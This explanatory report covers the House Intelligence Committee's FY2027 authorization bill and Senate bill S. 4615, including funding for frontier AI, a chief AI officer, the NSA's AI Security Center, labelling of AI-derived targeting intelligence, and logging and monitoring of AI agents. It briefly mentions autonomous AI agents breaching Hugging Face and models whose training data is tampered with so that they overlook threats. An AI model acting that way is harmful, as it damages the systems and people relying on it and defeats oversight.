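# The House Intelligence Committee's Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 and its provisions on artificial intelligence

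## What the committee approved, and what an intelligence authorization act does

The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 (H.R. 9624) is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would permit spending by federal intelligence agencies from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027, and change many of the rules they work under. Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (the House Intelligence Committee), introduced it on July 9, 2026. The committee approved it on July 20 in a closed session at the US Capitol.

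Crawford described the bill that day as having "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". In the accompanying statement, the committee listed more money for frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, and a larger role for the AI Security Center, the part of the National Security Agency that works to protect AI systems from attack, theft and misuse.

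AI takes up a fairly small share of the committee's list. Other parts of the bill cover intelligence drawn from public and purchased data, the detection of foreign spies, and ties to China, Russia and Iran at national laboratories, at universities and among former officials. The bill would also give the agencies' inspector general law enforcement powers and make the agencies show Congress more of their spending. Smaller items include a ban on trading in prediction markets with nonpublic information, limits on releasing sensitive satellite images, and a Cover Enhancement Authority, which the committee describes only as "aimed at ensuring security of certain intelligence activities".

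The July 20 session was a markup, the meeting at which a committee's members go through a bill, vote on changes to it and decide whether to send it to the full chamber. BillTrack50's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, gives the result as "Ordered to be Reported (Amended) by Voice Vote". "Ordered to be reported" means that the committee agreed to send the bill on to the House, and "amended" means that it changed the text first. In a voice vote the members call out aye or no together and nobody records names, so the result gives no sign of who objected, or whether anyone did. It fits broad agreement between the parties. It would equally fit a minority that disliked parts of the bill and saw no use in asking for a count. (The Senate's intelligence committee had approved its own version in May by a recorded 14 to 3, according to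 Legis1 (2026), a legislative news service.)

### The agencies and the people who oversee them

The intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 government organizations that do intelligence work, including the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and parts of the FBI. Most are part of larger departments and answer to the heads of those departments, which makes coordination an ongoing problem.

Congress's main answer to that problem was to create the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) traces the office's creation to the findings of a national commission, which reported in July 2004 on the failures of intelligence, policy and organization that had left the country open to the attacks. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates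 the 18 organizations without running most of them day to day. Much of H.R. 9624 works through the DNI. For example, the chief AI officer would serve in ODNI and advise the DNI.

Two committees of Congress oversee the IC, one in each chamber, and each writes its own version of the yearly authorization bill. Jim Himes of Connecticut is the House committee's senior Democrat, or ranking member. These committees matter more than most because few others can check the agencies' work, and reporters, courts and outside researchers see little of a secret program. Crawford argued on July 20 that the House committee has "a heightened responsibility to conduct rigorous oversight" because the IC works out of public view. The committee typically writes and debates most of the bill behind closed doors and then releases an unclassified version, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured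 in House intel bill*.

### Permission to spend, and the money itself

Congress handles federal spending through two kinds of law, authorizations and appropriations. An authorization, such as an intelligence authorization act, permits an agency to carry on an activity, often up to a stated sum, and sets conditions. An appropriation lets the agency draw money from the Treasury. Different committees write the two on different timetables, and the amounts can differ.

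Authorization and appropriations bills use different wording. The key phrase in last year's House authorization bill, as introduced in Congress, is "There is authorized to be appropriated", followed by a sum. That wording does not itself provide money. A draft defense spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) uses wording that does, opening with "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury".

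The Intelligence Community Management Account, which pays for the DNI's coordinating work, is one example with public figures. Last year's House bill, as introduced, would have authorized $642 million for the account for fiscal year 2026. OpenOMB's *Intelligence Community Management Account*, which draws on federal budget documents, shows that Congress appropriated $629,128,000 in a law the President signed on February 3, 2026. That was about $13 million less than the House bill would have authorized, and the law was signed four months into the fiscal year.

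When the House Intelligence Committee refers to "significantly increasing funding" for frontier AI models, it means raising the amount the agencies may receive. Appropriators must agree before an agency can spend the increase. Most intelligence money is in the annual defense spending bill. The House Appropriations Committee advanced its version, H.R. 9495, by 34 votes to 27 on June 24, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert's FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). That was more than two weeks before Crawford introduced H.R. 9624. The Senate draft is dated November 15, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

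The authorization act can still set policy on its own. The official title of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026) describes a bill to authorize appropriations for intelligence activities, for the Management Account and for the CIA's retirement system, "and for other purposes". Nearly all of the policy falls under those other purposes. Congress can use them to create an office, forbid a practice or demand a report, and such a provision can take effect without new money. An increase for AI models could have no effect if the appropriators declined to fund it, but a legal requirement that the IC have a chief AI officer would bind the DNI either way.

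It would bind the DNI only if the bill became law, and the bill still has to go through the full House, the Senate and the President. The two intelligence committees usually negotiate a common text. Last year's was enacted as Division F of the annual defense policy law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Provisions can be dropped along the way. Federal News Network reports that last year's final version left out the House bill's major changes to the handling of open-source intelligence.

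### Why the figures are secret, and how a secret figure becomes law

The public knows how much the administration requested in total, but very little about how the money would be divided. On April 21, 2026, the DNI disclosed a request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program (NIP), the main intelligence budget, under a 2010 law that governs such disclosures. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the same figure and explains that, apart from limited unclassified sums, the committee cannot publish the details of its budget recommendations because they are classified. The $81.9 billion is the administration's request, not the amount that either committee approved.

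H.R. 9624, as Crawford introduced it, contains two unclassified sums, $591 million for the Management Account and $514 million for the CIA Retirement and Disability Fund. Together they equal about 1.3% of the NIP request. The committee rewrote the bill before approving it, so either sum may have changed, though the retirement figure looks stable. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* includes exactly $514 million in mandatory spending (payments that existing law already requires), which is very probably the same money. The Management Account figure is some $38 million less than Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026. This may not mean a cut to the DNI's office, because BillTrack50's summary of the July 9 text mentions additional amounts for the same account in the classified part of the bill. Nobody without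 access to those amounts can tell whether the total falls.

The act authorizes spending on intelligence activities in general terms. A separate section sets the specific amounts by referring to a classified Schedule of Authorizations, which is in effect a table of programs and sums. Because the act incorporates the Schedule by reference, the Schedule "has the legal status of public law", in the words of the Senate committee's report. An agency head has to treat its figures as if Congress had printed them in the statute.

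The Schedule is part of a larger document, the classified annex, which also contains much of the committees' detailed direction to the agencies. The Senate committee says that the Schedule has the force of law, but does not say this about the annex as a whole. The difference may matter less in practice than in law, because an agency that ignored the rest of the annex would face the same committee the following year.

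Few people are allowed to read these documents. The Senate committee makes its annex available to the President and to both chambers' appropriations committees, and any senator may review it under the Senate's rules. H.R. 9624, as introduced, similarly provides the Schedule to the appropriations committees and the President. Last year's House bill barred the President from publicly disclosing any part of the Schedule except as provided by a 2007 law on intelligence budget totals, as needed to carry out the budget, or as required by another law.

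Defenders of this system usually argue that a detailed budget would show a foreign government which collection methods the United States is expanding and which it is giving up. But the system also prevents the public from judging the size of what Congress approves. For example, Federal News Network found no specifics on AI funding in the unclassified text beyond the committee's word "significantly". The public does not know how large the increase is, what level it starts from, or how it is divided between intelligence analysis and cyber operations.

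### What is on the public record

Anyone who looks up H.R. 9624 by number will probably find the July 9 text first, which is a poor guide to what the committee approved. PolicySoup's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a page on a bill-summary site, lists the two public sums, the classified Schedule with its rules on distribution and disclosure, a clause allowing for pay and benefit increases, and another under which authorizing money for an activity does not make an otherwise unlawful activity lawful. BillTrack50's summary of the same text matches on every point, and neither summary mentions AI, open-source intelligence or the inspector general. PolicySoup rates the bill a "routine technical authorization with limited controversy", which is fair for the July 9 version but does not cover the later one.

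The policy provisions came in an amendment in the nature of a substitute, or "ANS", which the House Intelligence Committee (2026) posted for its July 20 session. Such an amendment replaces everything after a bill's opening formula, the enacting clause, with a complete new text, but the bill keeps its number and title. The committee did the same last year when it reported H.R. 5167 with the instruction to "Strike all after the enacting clause and insert the following".

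Outsiders so had little time to react. Legis1 found no significant public statements about the bill from committee members in the weeks before the markup and took this as a sign of "relatively little public controversy". That is weak evidence, because the published text contained little to argue about. But some outside groups were already lobbying. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike and the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund both disclosed lobbying on AI in connection with the coming act in their filings for the first three months of 2026, before there was a House bill.

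A committee's written report normally explains a bill section by section, but it can come weeks after the vote. Last year the committee held its voice vote on September 10 and filed its report on November 28, eleven weeks later, according to the timeline in Plural Policy's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

The committee's July 20 statement, which links to the unclassified text, gives the broadest account of the bill as approved. However, it is the committee's description of its own bill, with mostly one line per measure. The statement is the source for the expansion of the AI Security Center, the sharing of information on AI threats, the conditions on national laboratories and universities, and the ten-year restriction on former officials who represent entities linked to foreign adversaries. It includes almost no definitions, exceptions or dates for these measures.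 Federal News Network's article covers fewer measures but quotes the unclassified text on budgets, audits and prediction markets. The article is also the source for the chief AI officer's place in ODNI and the staffing figures that agencies would have to report on open-source work.

The prediction-market measure appears in both, but the committee's one-line version leaves out a lot. It describes a flat ban on IC officers, employees and contractors "trading on polymarkets using nonpublic information" (Polymarket is one company that runs such a market). Under the wording that Federal News Network quotes, the DNI would have to issue guidance imposing the ban. The ban would also cover using one's position to manipulate a market, and it would not apply "as may be necessary to conduct authorized intelligence activities". Any of the one-line items, including those on AI, could omit an exception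 that broad.

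## The case for faster and better coordinated use of AI

The committee's Republican majority argues for its AI measures mainly in terms of competition with foreign powers. Crawford tied the whole bill to a global race, and the committee said the AI measures would improve the agencies' "capabilities, coordination, and safety". It did not explain who is ahead in the race or how much a lead would help a spy agency, so readers have to infer much of the argument from the measures. Paying for "expanded access" to frontier models makes sense if too few analysts and cyber operators can use good ones now. Appointing someone "to coordinate and strategize across the intelligence enterprise" makes sense if the agencies are each testing, buying and approving AI on their own.

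The argument runs roughly as follows. Much intelligence work is translating and sorting more material than people have time to read, and much cyber work is finding weak points in software. AI models can do a good deal of both. Private companies build the strongest models and replace them often, so the government that starts using each new model first has the advantage. An agency that took a year to approve each model would always be using one that was a year out of date.

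Congress has already legislated on this rivalry. A law of December 18, 2025 gave the DNI 60 days to write standards for removing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security purposes. (PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces the text from the federal code.) In an April 2026 job notice, ODNI described its directorate that handles AI as "squarely focused on winning the geostrategic competition".

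None of this is evidence that foreign services are adopting AI faster or using it better. If the committee has such evidence, it is presumably secret, so outsiders have to take that claim on trust. They can check more of the committee's other claim, that American agencies have poor access to the best models and adopt them separately.

### More money for frontier models

The committee wants more funding for frontier models "for intelligence and cyber missions". It has not published the amount, but the published totals for the National Intelligence Program allow a few inferences.

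The administration requested $73.4 billion for fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-181*. The request rose about 12% to $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51*. The request for fiscal year 2027 is also $81.9 billion. If the House committee kept to that total, a large increase for AI had to come out of some other intelligence program. The committee could also have exceeded the request, but public information doesn't show which it did.

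The totals are also too coarse to reveal an AI increase. They are given in billions of dollars to one decimal place, so two years that look identical could differ by nearly $100 million. A tenth of a percent of the NIP request is about $82 million, which would probably buy many software subscriptions but little data center capacity. The increase could triple a small trial or expand a large program by a fifth.

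It is also unclear what the agencies would buy. "Access" might mean subscriptions, or computers to run a model inside a classified network. "Use" might mean training staff, or connecting a model to an agency's databases. "Cyber missions" could mean defending American networks, breaking into foreign ones, or both. Executive Gov, a trade publication, says the money is for "intelligence collection and cyber operations", which suggests offensive operations more strongly than the committee's wording does. The committee's wording is the better guide, and it is broad enough to include defense.

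The cyber half of the case has some recent public support. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of House members pressed the chamber's leaders in September 2026 to act on AI after autonomous agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of steps with little human direction. Breaking into a commercial site is different from breaking into a foreign ministry, but agencies that defend networks now have to plan for attackers who have such agents, and those that attack networks will want their own. The House members, however, responded to the breach by asking for stronger oversight of AI systems, so it is a reason for the agencies to spend the money carefully as well as a reason to spend it.

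The committee's statement sets no deadline for agencies to offer their staff a frontier model and no target for how many people should have one. An agency could therefore receive the money and still be slow to provide the models.

### What slows the agencies down

Public evidence suggests that the agencies already use AI a good deal. Robert Malpass, the Pentagon's deputy chief digital and AI officer for intelligence, said that AI is already a basic part of some of the department's most important work, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. AFCEA also reports him saying that demand for AI training had exceeded expectations, so his office had to add classes and run them more often. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency are making changes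 to support rapid adoption. ODNI's job notice refers to a "Mission AI Campaign", one of several 18-to-36-month efforts meant to build capabilities that agencies can share.

Officials have reasons to sound upbeat about their own programs, and none of these accounts includes the number of users or any measure of whether the work improved. Still, the accounts are evidence against the simplest version of the majority's case, that the agencies have barely started using AI. Staff seem to want the tools and to have some of them. They are more likely to be short of current models that their agency has approved and can run on its classified networks.

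Classified computing is probably the hardest obstacle. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the rules. Avril Haines, DNI under President Biden, signed it on January 17, 2025, three days before leaving office. If an agency trains a commercial model further on top secret reports, its AI officer must judge whether the model could reveal or recreate them. If it could, every answer is classified by default at the highest level of any material the model has been given, even if the question was about a newspaper article. Staff may mark an answer differently where classification guidance allows it. The model must also run on a system approved for that level.

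An agency in this position needs its own copy of the model in a secure data center and cannot just open an account on a company's website. It has to replace that copy each time the company releases a better model. More money would help, because secure computers are expensive.

More money would do less to speed up approvals. The directive requires each agency to set up its own process for deciding whether to accept an AI system for use or reuse, so in principle 18 organizations could each examine the same model. Some repetition is sensible, since a model that translates radio broadcasts well may be bad at judging whether an informant is lying. But much of the testing would be the same at every agency.

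Haines's directive leaves room for experiments by exempting tests of commercial products before purchase, as long as nobody uses the products in operations. The December 2025 law went further by requiring the IC's chief AI officer to set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can try out models before buying them.

Purchasing rules also cause delay. In its explanation of its 2027 defense spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies". The complaint was about the whole military, but it probably applies to some degree to the NSA and the several other intelligence agencies within the Defense Department. Congress has tried to help with standard contracts. Section 6602 of last year's defense policy law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), requires the IC's chief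 information officer to draft model terms that settle rights over data, reduce dependence on proprietary information and favor products that work with one another. Agency heads have to consider these terms but may decline to use them. A developer can also set its own conditions, as the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic has shown.

### A chief AI officer for the intelligence community

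Allison Curran is the IC's chief AI officer, according to ODNI's *Leadership*. Curran, an analytical chemist who earlier worked on technology policy at the White House, is also Deputy DNI for Policy and Capabilities and ODNI's director for science and technology. When the House committee approved its bill, Federal News Network wrote that the position of IC chief AI officer did not exist in statute and that it was unclear whether anyone was doing the job. ODNI's *Deputy DNI, Policy and Capabilities* had listed all three of Curran's titles in June 2026, the month before the vote.

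The post dates from the Biden administration. In 2024 Haines's science and technology adviser, John Beieler, became chief AI officer and began to lead a council of AI officers from the 18 agencies, Federal News Network reported. In 2025 Haines issued a directive requiring the DNI to designate such an officer. Curran now chairs the council.

The point about statute is also partly out of date, because the law of December 2025 mentions the officer by title and assigns the post some work. The officer has to set standards for testing AI models in proportion to their risk, with benchmarks for qualities such as accuracy, safety, fairness and lawfulness in common tasks like machine translation. The officer also has to help the IC's chief information officer identify, by December 18, 2026, the AI systems that other agencies could most easily reuse. But the law does not require the DNI to appoint such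 an officer, and it allows the DNI to assign the testing standards to "any officer" instead.

The House bill would close that gap by establishing the position within ODNI. The officer would be the DNI's chief adviser on AI and would lead strategies for adopting it across the agencies. The committee's statement sets no date for an appointment, lists no qualifications, and does not mention Senate confirmation. With Curran already in place, the DNI could probably comply without changing anything.

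The main gain would be permanence. A DNI can rewrite a directive, and some Republicans want a much smaller ODNI, so a post that rests on a directive is vulnerable. However, the arrangement has already survived one change of administration without a statute. After President Trump took office in January 2025, ODNI kept the directive and made what it called technical amendments to reflect executive orders, including those that ended federal diversity programs. The stronger evidence for the committee may be that Federal News Network, which covers federal management, could not tell in July whether anyone held the post. This suggests that any such officer was not prominent in Washington.

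As Federal News Network describes the bill, the officer would advise and lead on strategy, neither of which involves giving orders. The existing directive gives the officer more authority. The officer can issue guidance on AI that analyzes information about Americans, and agencies must implement it. The officer also writes a common framework for managing AI risk, which agencies must use, and designates a central registry where they must record their models.

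The officer cannot order an agency to buy a model or to stop using one. An agency may waive the minimum risk practices in the common framework and need only report the waiver to the officer within three days. Agency heads choose their own AI officers, in coordination with the IC-wide officer. In the December 2025 law, Congress specified that the new testing rules do not authorize officials to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". The officer currently writes rules and can see which agencies depart from them. A statute that described the officer only as an adviser would not necessarily end this role, because the DNI could keep delegating the work.

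### Whether a coordinator without a budget can change much

An obvious objection to the idea is that agencies respond to funding, and the chief AI officer has none to give out. An agency whose head answers to a cabinet secretary could attend the council's meetings, agree with the strategy and still buy what it had planned to. The record so far gives this objection some support. A December 2023 law gave the DNI one year to set policies for acquiring and using AI across the agencies, and Haines signed the directive 26 days after the deadline.

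But the officer can influence spending through the DNI. The same part of the federal code requires the DNI to give agency heads guidance on including AI, and the data and computers it needs, in their NIP budgets. An officer whom the DNI trusts could write much of that guidance. Curran can also influence spending through acquisition. According to ODNI's *Policy and Capabilities*, Curran's directorate includes the office that serves as the IC's senior acquisition executive, which works to make new capabilities available quickly.

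Both routes have limits. The budget guidance covers only the NIP, not the military's separate intelligence budget. The link to acquisition comes from Curran's job as deputy director, so a successor who held only the AI title would not have it. The House committee could have tied the two jobs together or given the AI officer a formal role in reviewing budgets, but its summary mentions neither.

Some of the most useful coordination costs little. If one agency accepted another's test results, it could save months without moving any money. The budget objection is therefore strong for large purchases such as secure data centers but weaker for duplicated testing and approval. The 2025 law encourages this kind of coordination. Once the chief information officer has identified the reusable systems, each agency's AI officer must adopt a policy of sharing custom-built code and model weights (the numbers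 that make up a trained model) with agencies that rely on the same systems. Sharing is required only "to the extent practical" and must not endanger sources and methods, so a reluctant agency could fairly easily hold back.

It is also a little early for another law. The committee approved its bill seven months after Congress passed the reuse requirement and five months before the list of reusable systems was due. The existing officer may already have enough power if the agencies share the listed systems. If they don't, merely giving the same officer a firmer title in law is unlikely to make much difference.

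The officer's influence will depend in part on the DNI's. Jay Clayton became DNI on August 3, 2026, two weeks after the committee's vote. In October the President chose Clayton to lead a new federal task force on AI (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). In November Clayton also took on the White House cyber office until the Senate acts on Kirsten Davies's nomination as national cyber director (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). An AI adviser to someone with all three jobs could have influence well beyond the intelligence agencies, though Clayton will have less time for each job and the cyber assignment is temporary.

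### The NSA's AI Security Center

In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center, which would bring together the agency's work on protecting AI. Working with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, the center published advice in April 2024 on how organizations can secure AI systems they have bought from someone else.

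AI systems need somewhat different protection than other software does. The federal code has the DNI set conditions for testing models against techniques that undermine their "availability, integrity, or privacy". Attacks on availability knock a model offline, attacks on integrity make it give wrong answers, for instance by tampering with its training data, and attacks on privacy extract information it should not reveal. Intelligence agencies have particular reason to worry about integrity, because a model that has learned to overlook one country's submarines without anyone noticing could do more harm than one that crashes.

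The House bill would "codify and expand" the center's role. Codifying an office means writing it into permanent law. An agency can close or merge an office it created on its own authority, or move the staff to more urgent work. Once a statute requires the office, closing it takes another act of Congress, and the committees can ask each year about the duties the statute assigns it. Codifying the center would not by itself give it any staff or money.

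The expansion is harder to assess because the committee has not publicly described the center's new role. The center could test models before the agencies buy them, which would support the chief AI officer's work on common standards. It could also help AI companies protect their models from theft by foreign spies, or look for flaws in foreign models. All three roles would fit the word "expand", but each would need different people and legal powers. The committee also has not published a deadline for the NSA's director to act.

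The intelligence bill could also create overlap. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If both bills passed, two federal centers would have a permanent role in AI security. There are decent reasons to have both. The NSA knows how foreign services break into systems and can use secret intelligence to warn of an attack, while a company might prefer to show an unreleased model to a civilian office than to a spy agency. But Congress would need to decide which center a company should call when it finds an intruder in its systems.

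### Sharing information on AI threats and safety

Agencies already have some duty to warn one another. Under Haines's directive, an agency that expects a change in its AI to seriously disrupt another agency's work has to tell the IC's chief AI officer at least 30 days ahead, or as soon as practicable if the change is unexpected. Each agency must also have a procedure for reporting misuse of AI. When a contractor's AI system shows risks to safety, security or civil liberties, the directive calls for sharing the information within the IC and with the Pentagon.

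The House bill would "strengthen requirements for greater information sharing on AI threats and safety". The committee's summary does not specify who would have to share what, with whom, or how quickly. "AI threats" could refer to a foreign service stealing a model, hackers using one, or a model doing damage its users did not intend. The NSA might be the first to learn of a theft, while the agency running a faulty model would be the first to notice the fault. Executive Gov calls the sharing "governmentwide", which would extend it to departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security, but the committee's summary does not describe it that broadly.

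The committee is specific elsewhere in the bill. For a trial program on ordinary cyber threats, ODNI would pick one state to receive monthly unclassified briefings from several federal agencies and would report after a year on whether to expand the program, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*. The public summary of the AI measure is less detailed, though the text in the bill itself may be just as specific.

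AI companies would be the most valuable participants because they see attacks on their models, and misuse of them, before anyone in government does. The summary mentions no requirements for these companies. This is some evidence that the measure would impose none, since the same list mentions universities, national laboratories and commercial satellite companies where the bill would put conditions on them. Agencies might still pass warnings to AI companies, or ask for information that the companies could decline to give.

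Agencies could also reach the companies through contracts, by requiring vendors to report break-ins and serious faults as a condition of sale. The IC's chief information officer could put such a clause in the model terms that last year's law requires. The clause would cover only companies that sell to the agencies, and only where an agency head chose to use it.

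## The case for firmer limits on how the agencies use AI

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, but he also wants Congress to know how the intelligence agencies use it, especially when that use could kill someone. He wrote several of the AI measures in S. 4615, the Senate's version of the authorization bill. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat on the House committee, says the House bill also adds oversight of AI.

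The case for such measures rests largely on how hard it is to discover an intelligence agency's mistakes. If a bank's software wrongly turns down a loan, the applicant can complain and a regulator can look at the records. If an agency wrongly takes a man abroad for a militant, he may never find out, and the agency may not either. A model's guess can also start to look like an established fact if people drop the warnings as they pass it from an analyst to a colleague and then to a military planner. AI also lets one analyst produce far more leads than anyone has time to check.

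Kelly therefore wants Congress to "build in safeguards for the American people before problems arise", according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*. The statement cites no case in which an AI error led an agency to the wrong person. Such a case would probably be secret, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that the tools are safe. Still, without one, the public argument is mostly about what could go wrong.

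### The rules already in force

Faster adoption was a stated aim of the main statute on AI in the intelligence agencies, which Congress passed in December 2022. The U.S. Code directs the DNI to set AI policies "to accelerate and increase the adoption" of the technology. The DNI must review or revise those policies every year.

The intelligence act for fiscal year 2026, part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), added some safety duties. Each agency head must "track and evaluate performance" of the AI that the agency buys or builds, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. The DNI must also apply the IC's AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models that agencies run on classified networks. Without that rule, an agency might have argued that a commercial chatbot was an office tool and not an intelligence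 system. The act also requires testing standards that cover object recognition, which an agency could use to find a missile launcher in a satellite image.

These duties are fairly weak. The act does not require a model to pass any test before an agency uses it, and agency heads do not have to send their evaluations to Congress. The AI provisions do not mention targeting.

The same act sets much firmer rules for the CIA's power to take action against drones at its installations. The CIA must notify the Justice Department within 30 days of using some of these powers and report to Congress every 90 days. The whole authority expires at the end of 2027. If the CIA fails to update a required list on time, it loses these powers until it does. None of the act's AI provisions has a comparable penalty.

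Haines's directive requires more of the agencies, but they can waive its risk practices and a later DNI can rewrite it. People who want firmer limits see this as the main weakness of the current system.

### What the Senate bill would require

The Senate Intelligence Committee also supports some uses of AI. In its report on the bill, it backs the CIA's use of AI to speed up declassification of the records of the Church Committee, the Senate's 1970s inquiry into the intelligence agencies. Mark Warner of Virginia, the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, said the bill increases both "support to and oversight of" the agencies' use of AI (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

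S. 4615 has eleven sections on AI, and two of them deal directly with lethal targeting. Section 706, which has no waiver, would give the DNI 60 days to set a labeling policy for intelligence that could reasonably help in choosing or finding a target. If an agency used AI to produce such intelligence, the label would have to identify the model, its task and someone who could answer questions about it.

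Kelly's office says that everyone who uses the material would see the label, "including military personnel", but the text published by Congress requires the label to stay visible only "on a system of the intelligence community". An officer working on an intelligence agency's system would see it. But the commands that carry out strikes are not part of the intelligence community, and the section does not require the label to stay on when the material moves to their systems. This looks like a significant gap, because those commands probably need the warning most.

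Section 702 would require the DNI to review how the agencies use AI in intelligence that informs lethal targeting, with 60 days for the policies and 90 days for the workflows. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the DNI, would examine how frontier models could introduce bias or errors, where each error arises and how to catch it. A report to the two intelligence committees within 180 days would describe each tool, how much autonomy it has, and whether a person must check its output before it goes out.

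The section would not itself require that check. The Senate committee's report describes the section as directing the DNI to issue policies that reduce the risks found, but under the bill's wording the DNI would change policies only "as the Director considers appropriate". A DNI who found serious problems could therefore leave the policies unchanged.

Section 705 would give Congress advance notice of new uses of AI. The DNI would send the intelligence committees a classified report 90 days after the bill became law and every 180 days after that, until October 2032. Each report would cover the new uses that any agency was considering for the following year, with their risks, the testing done so far and the testing still needed. A use would count as new if it was missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses, broke a restriction in that inventory, or was "high-impact" under executive branch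 policy.

The committees would receive these reports but would not have to approve anything in them. An agency that planned to break one of its own restrictions would have to report the plan, but the section would not stop it. An agency could also think of a use and start it between reports. And because the executive branch defines "high-impact", it could narrow the term and report less.

The firmest restriction, in Section 703, concerns AI agents, which the bill defines as systems that choose a series of actions and can carry them out directly. The DNI would have a year to review whether the IC's systems for controlling access to information work for agents, including whether officials can trace an agent's actions to a person with a security clearance. Until the review was complete, even if it took longer than a year, the DNI could not let an "external department or agency" use the IC's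 information in an agent. The section allows no waiver.

That ban would not stop the intelligence agencies from using their own agents in the meantime. After the review, the DNI would have to issue guidance on agents and consider requiring logs of their actions, continuous monitoring and ways to reverse unauthorized actions. Section 703 would also require the IC's chief AI officer to set up a process within 180 days for tracking security breaches of AI systems, and to study whether agencies should mark all intelligence that AI has generated or substantially changed.

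Section 711 would bar certain models from agencies' national security systems, but its exceptions would probably let an agency keep a model it badly wanted. Agencies would have to remove a model within 180 days if a federal court found that it had generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, or if an agency head confirmed that it failed a federal standard on such content. An agency could keep the model if it added adequate safeguards, or if its head issued a waiver for national security or research and told Congress within seven days. The agency could also give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

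The other six sections mostly require research, assessments and the sharing of information.

| Section of S. 4615 | Who would have to act | What they would have to do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 701 | NSA's AI Security Center, within 180 days | Run a three-year trial that shares threat intelligence with AI suppliers to the IC or the Pentagon | The trial could not set standards for developing or using AI |
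| 704 | NSA's AI Security Center | Give outside researchers subsidized facilities for work on AI security, including tests of unreleased models | Developers would have to consent to tests of their models |
| 707 | The IC's research agency, IARPA, starting within 90 days | Study how the agencies' use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict | Depends on funding |
| 708 | IARPA, starting within 90 days | Study what happens when hostile AI systems interact with the agencies' own | Depends on funding |
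| 709 | The DNI | Assess the risks at least 90 days before the government licenses exports of advanced AI technology or joins an AI agreement with a foreign government | An unfavorable assessment would not block the export or agreement |
| 710 | The NSA's director, within 90 days | Check whether the government's process for deciding when to disclose software flaws also works for flaws in AI | A new process only if the director finds the current one inadequate |

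Some of these provisions need more work. IARPA would have to brief Congress on both studies within 180 days of the bill becoming law, which could leave only three months for the research. Section 704 would also require the NSA to use computing resources provided under a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Kelly's office claims credit for the targeting review, the labels, the advance reports and the two IARPA studies. These provisions seem to have caused little argument. The committee adopted 22 amendments together by voice vote, very probably including Kelly's, and the only amendments that got recorded votes were about whistleblowers, location data and a missed deadline.

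### What is known of the House measure

Krishnamoorthi's measure is much harder to assess. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Secures Provisions on China, Iran, AI, and Prediction Markets* (2026) describes it as "new oversight of how artificial intelligence is deployed" across the IC, but does not say who would have to report, what they would report, or whether any use of AI would need approval first.

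The House Intelligence Committee's summary, published a day earlier, has no item that clearly matches Krishnamoorthi's measure. The closest are the chief AI officer and the sharing of information on AI threats and safety, but neither would necessarily put a check on how an agency uses a model. Federal News Network also reports a required evaluation of how AI could help manage open-source intelligence collection, but that concerns adoption more than limits. Krishnamoorthi's measure could be as demanding as Kelly's, or it could require only a single briefing.

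### An analyst and a possible target

Suppose an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency is looking for the person behind a series of rocket attacks on American troops. The analyst gives a frontier model several thousand intercepted messages and asks who seems to be giving the orders. The model picks out one man and lists the messages that point to him. The analyst reads some of them, agrees and writes a report. A military command may later use the report to decide whether to kill him.

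Under current rules, the agency must track how well the model performs, and the IC's AI policies cover the model even if the public can use a version of it. The agency must follow the risk practices in Haines's directive unless it has waived them. The analyst's report must also meet the IC's general standards for analysis, which S. 4615 would write into law. But the AI provisions of the fiscal year 2026 act do not require the analyst to tell readers that a model first suggested the name, or the agency to tell Congress that it finds possible targets this way.

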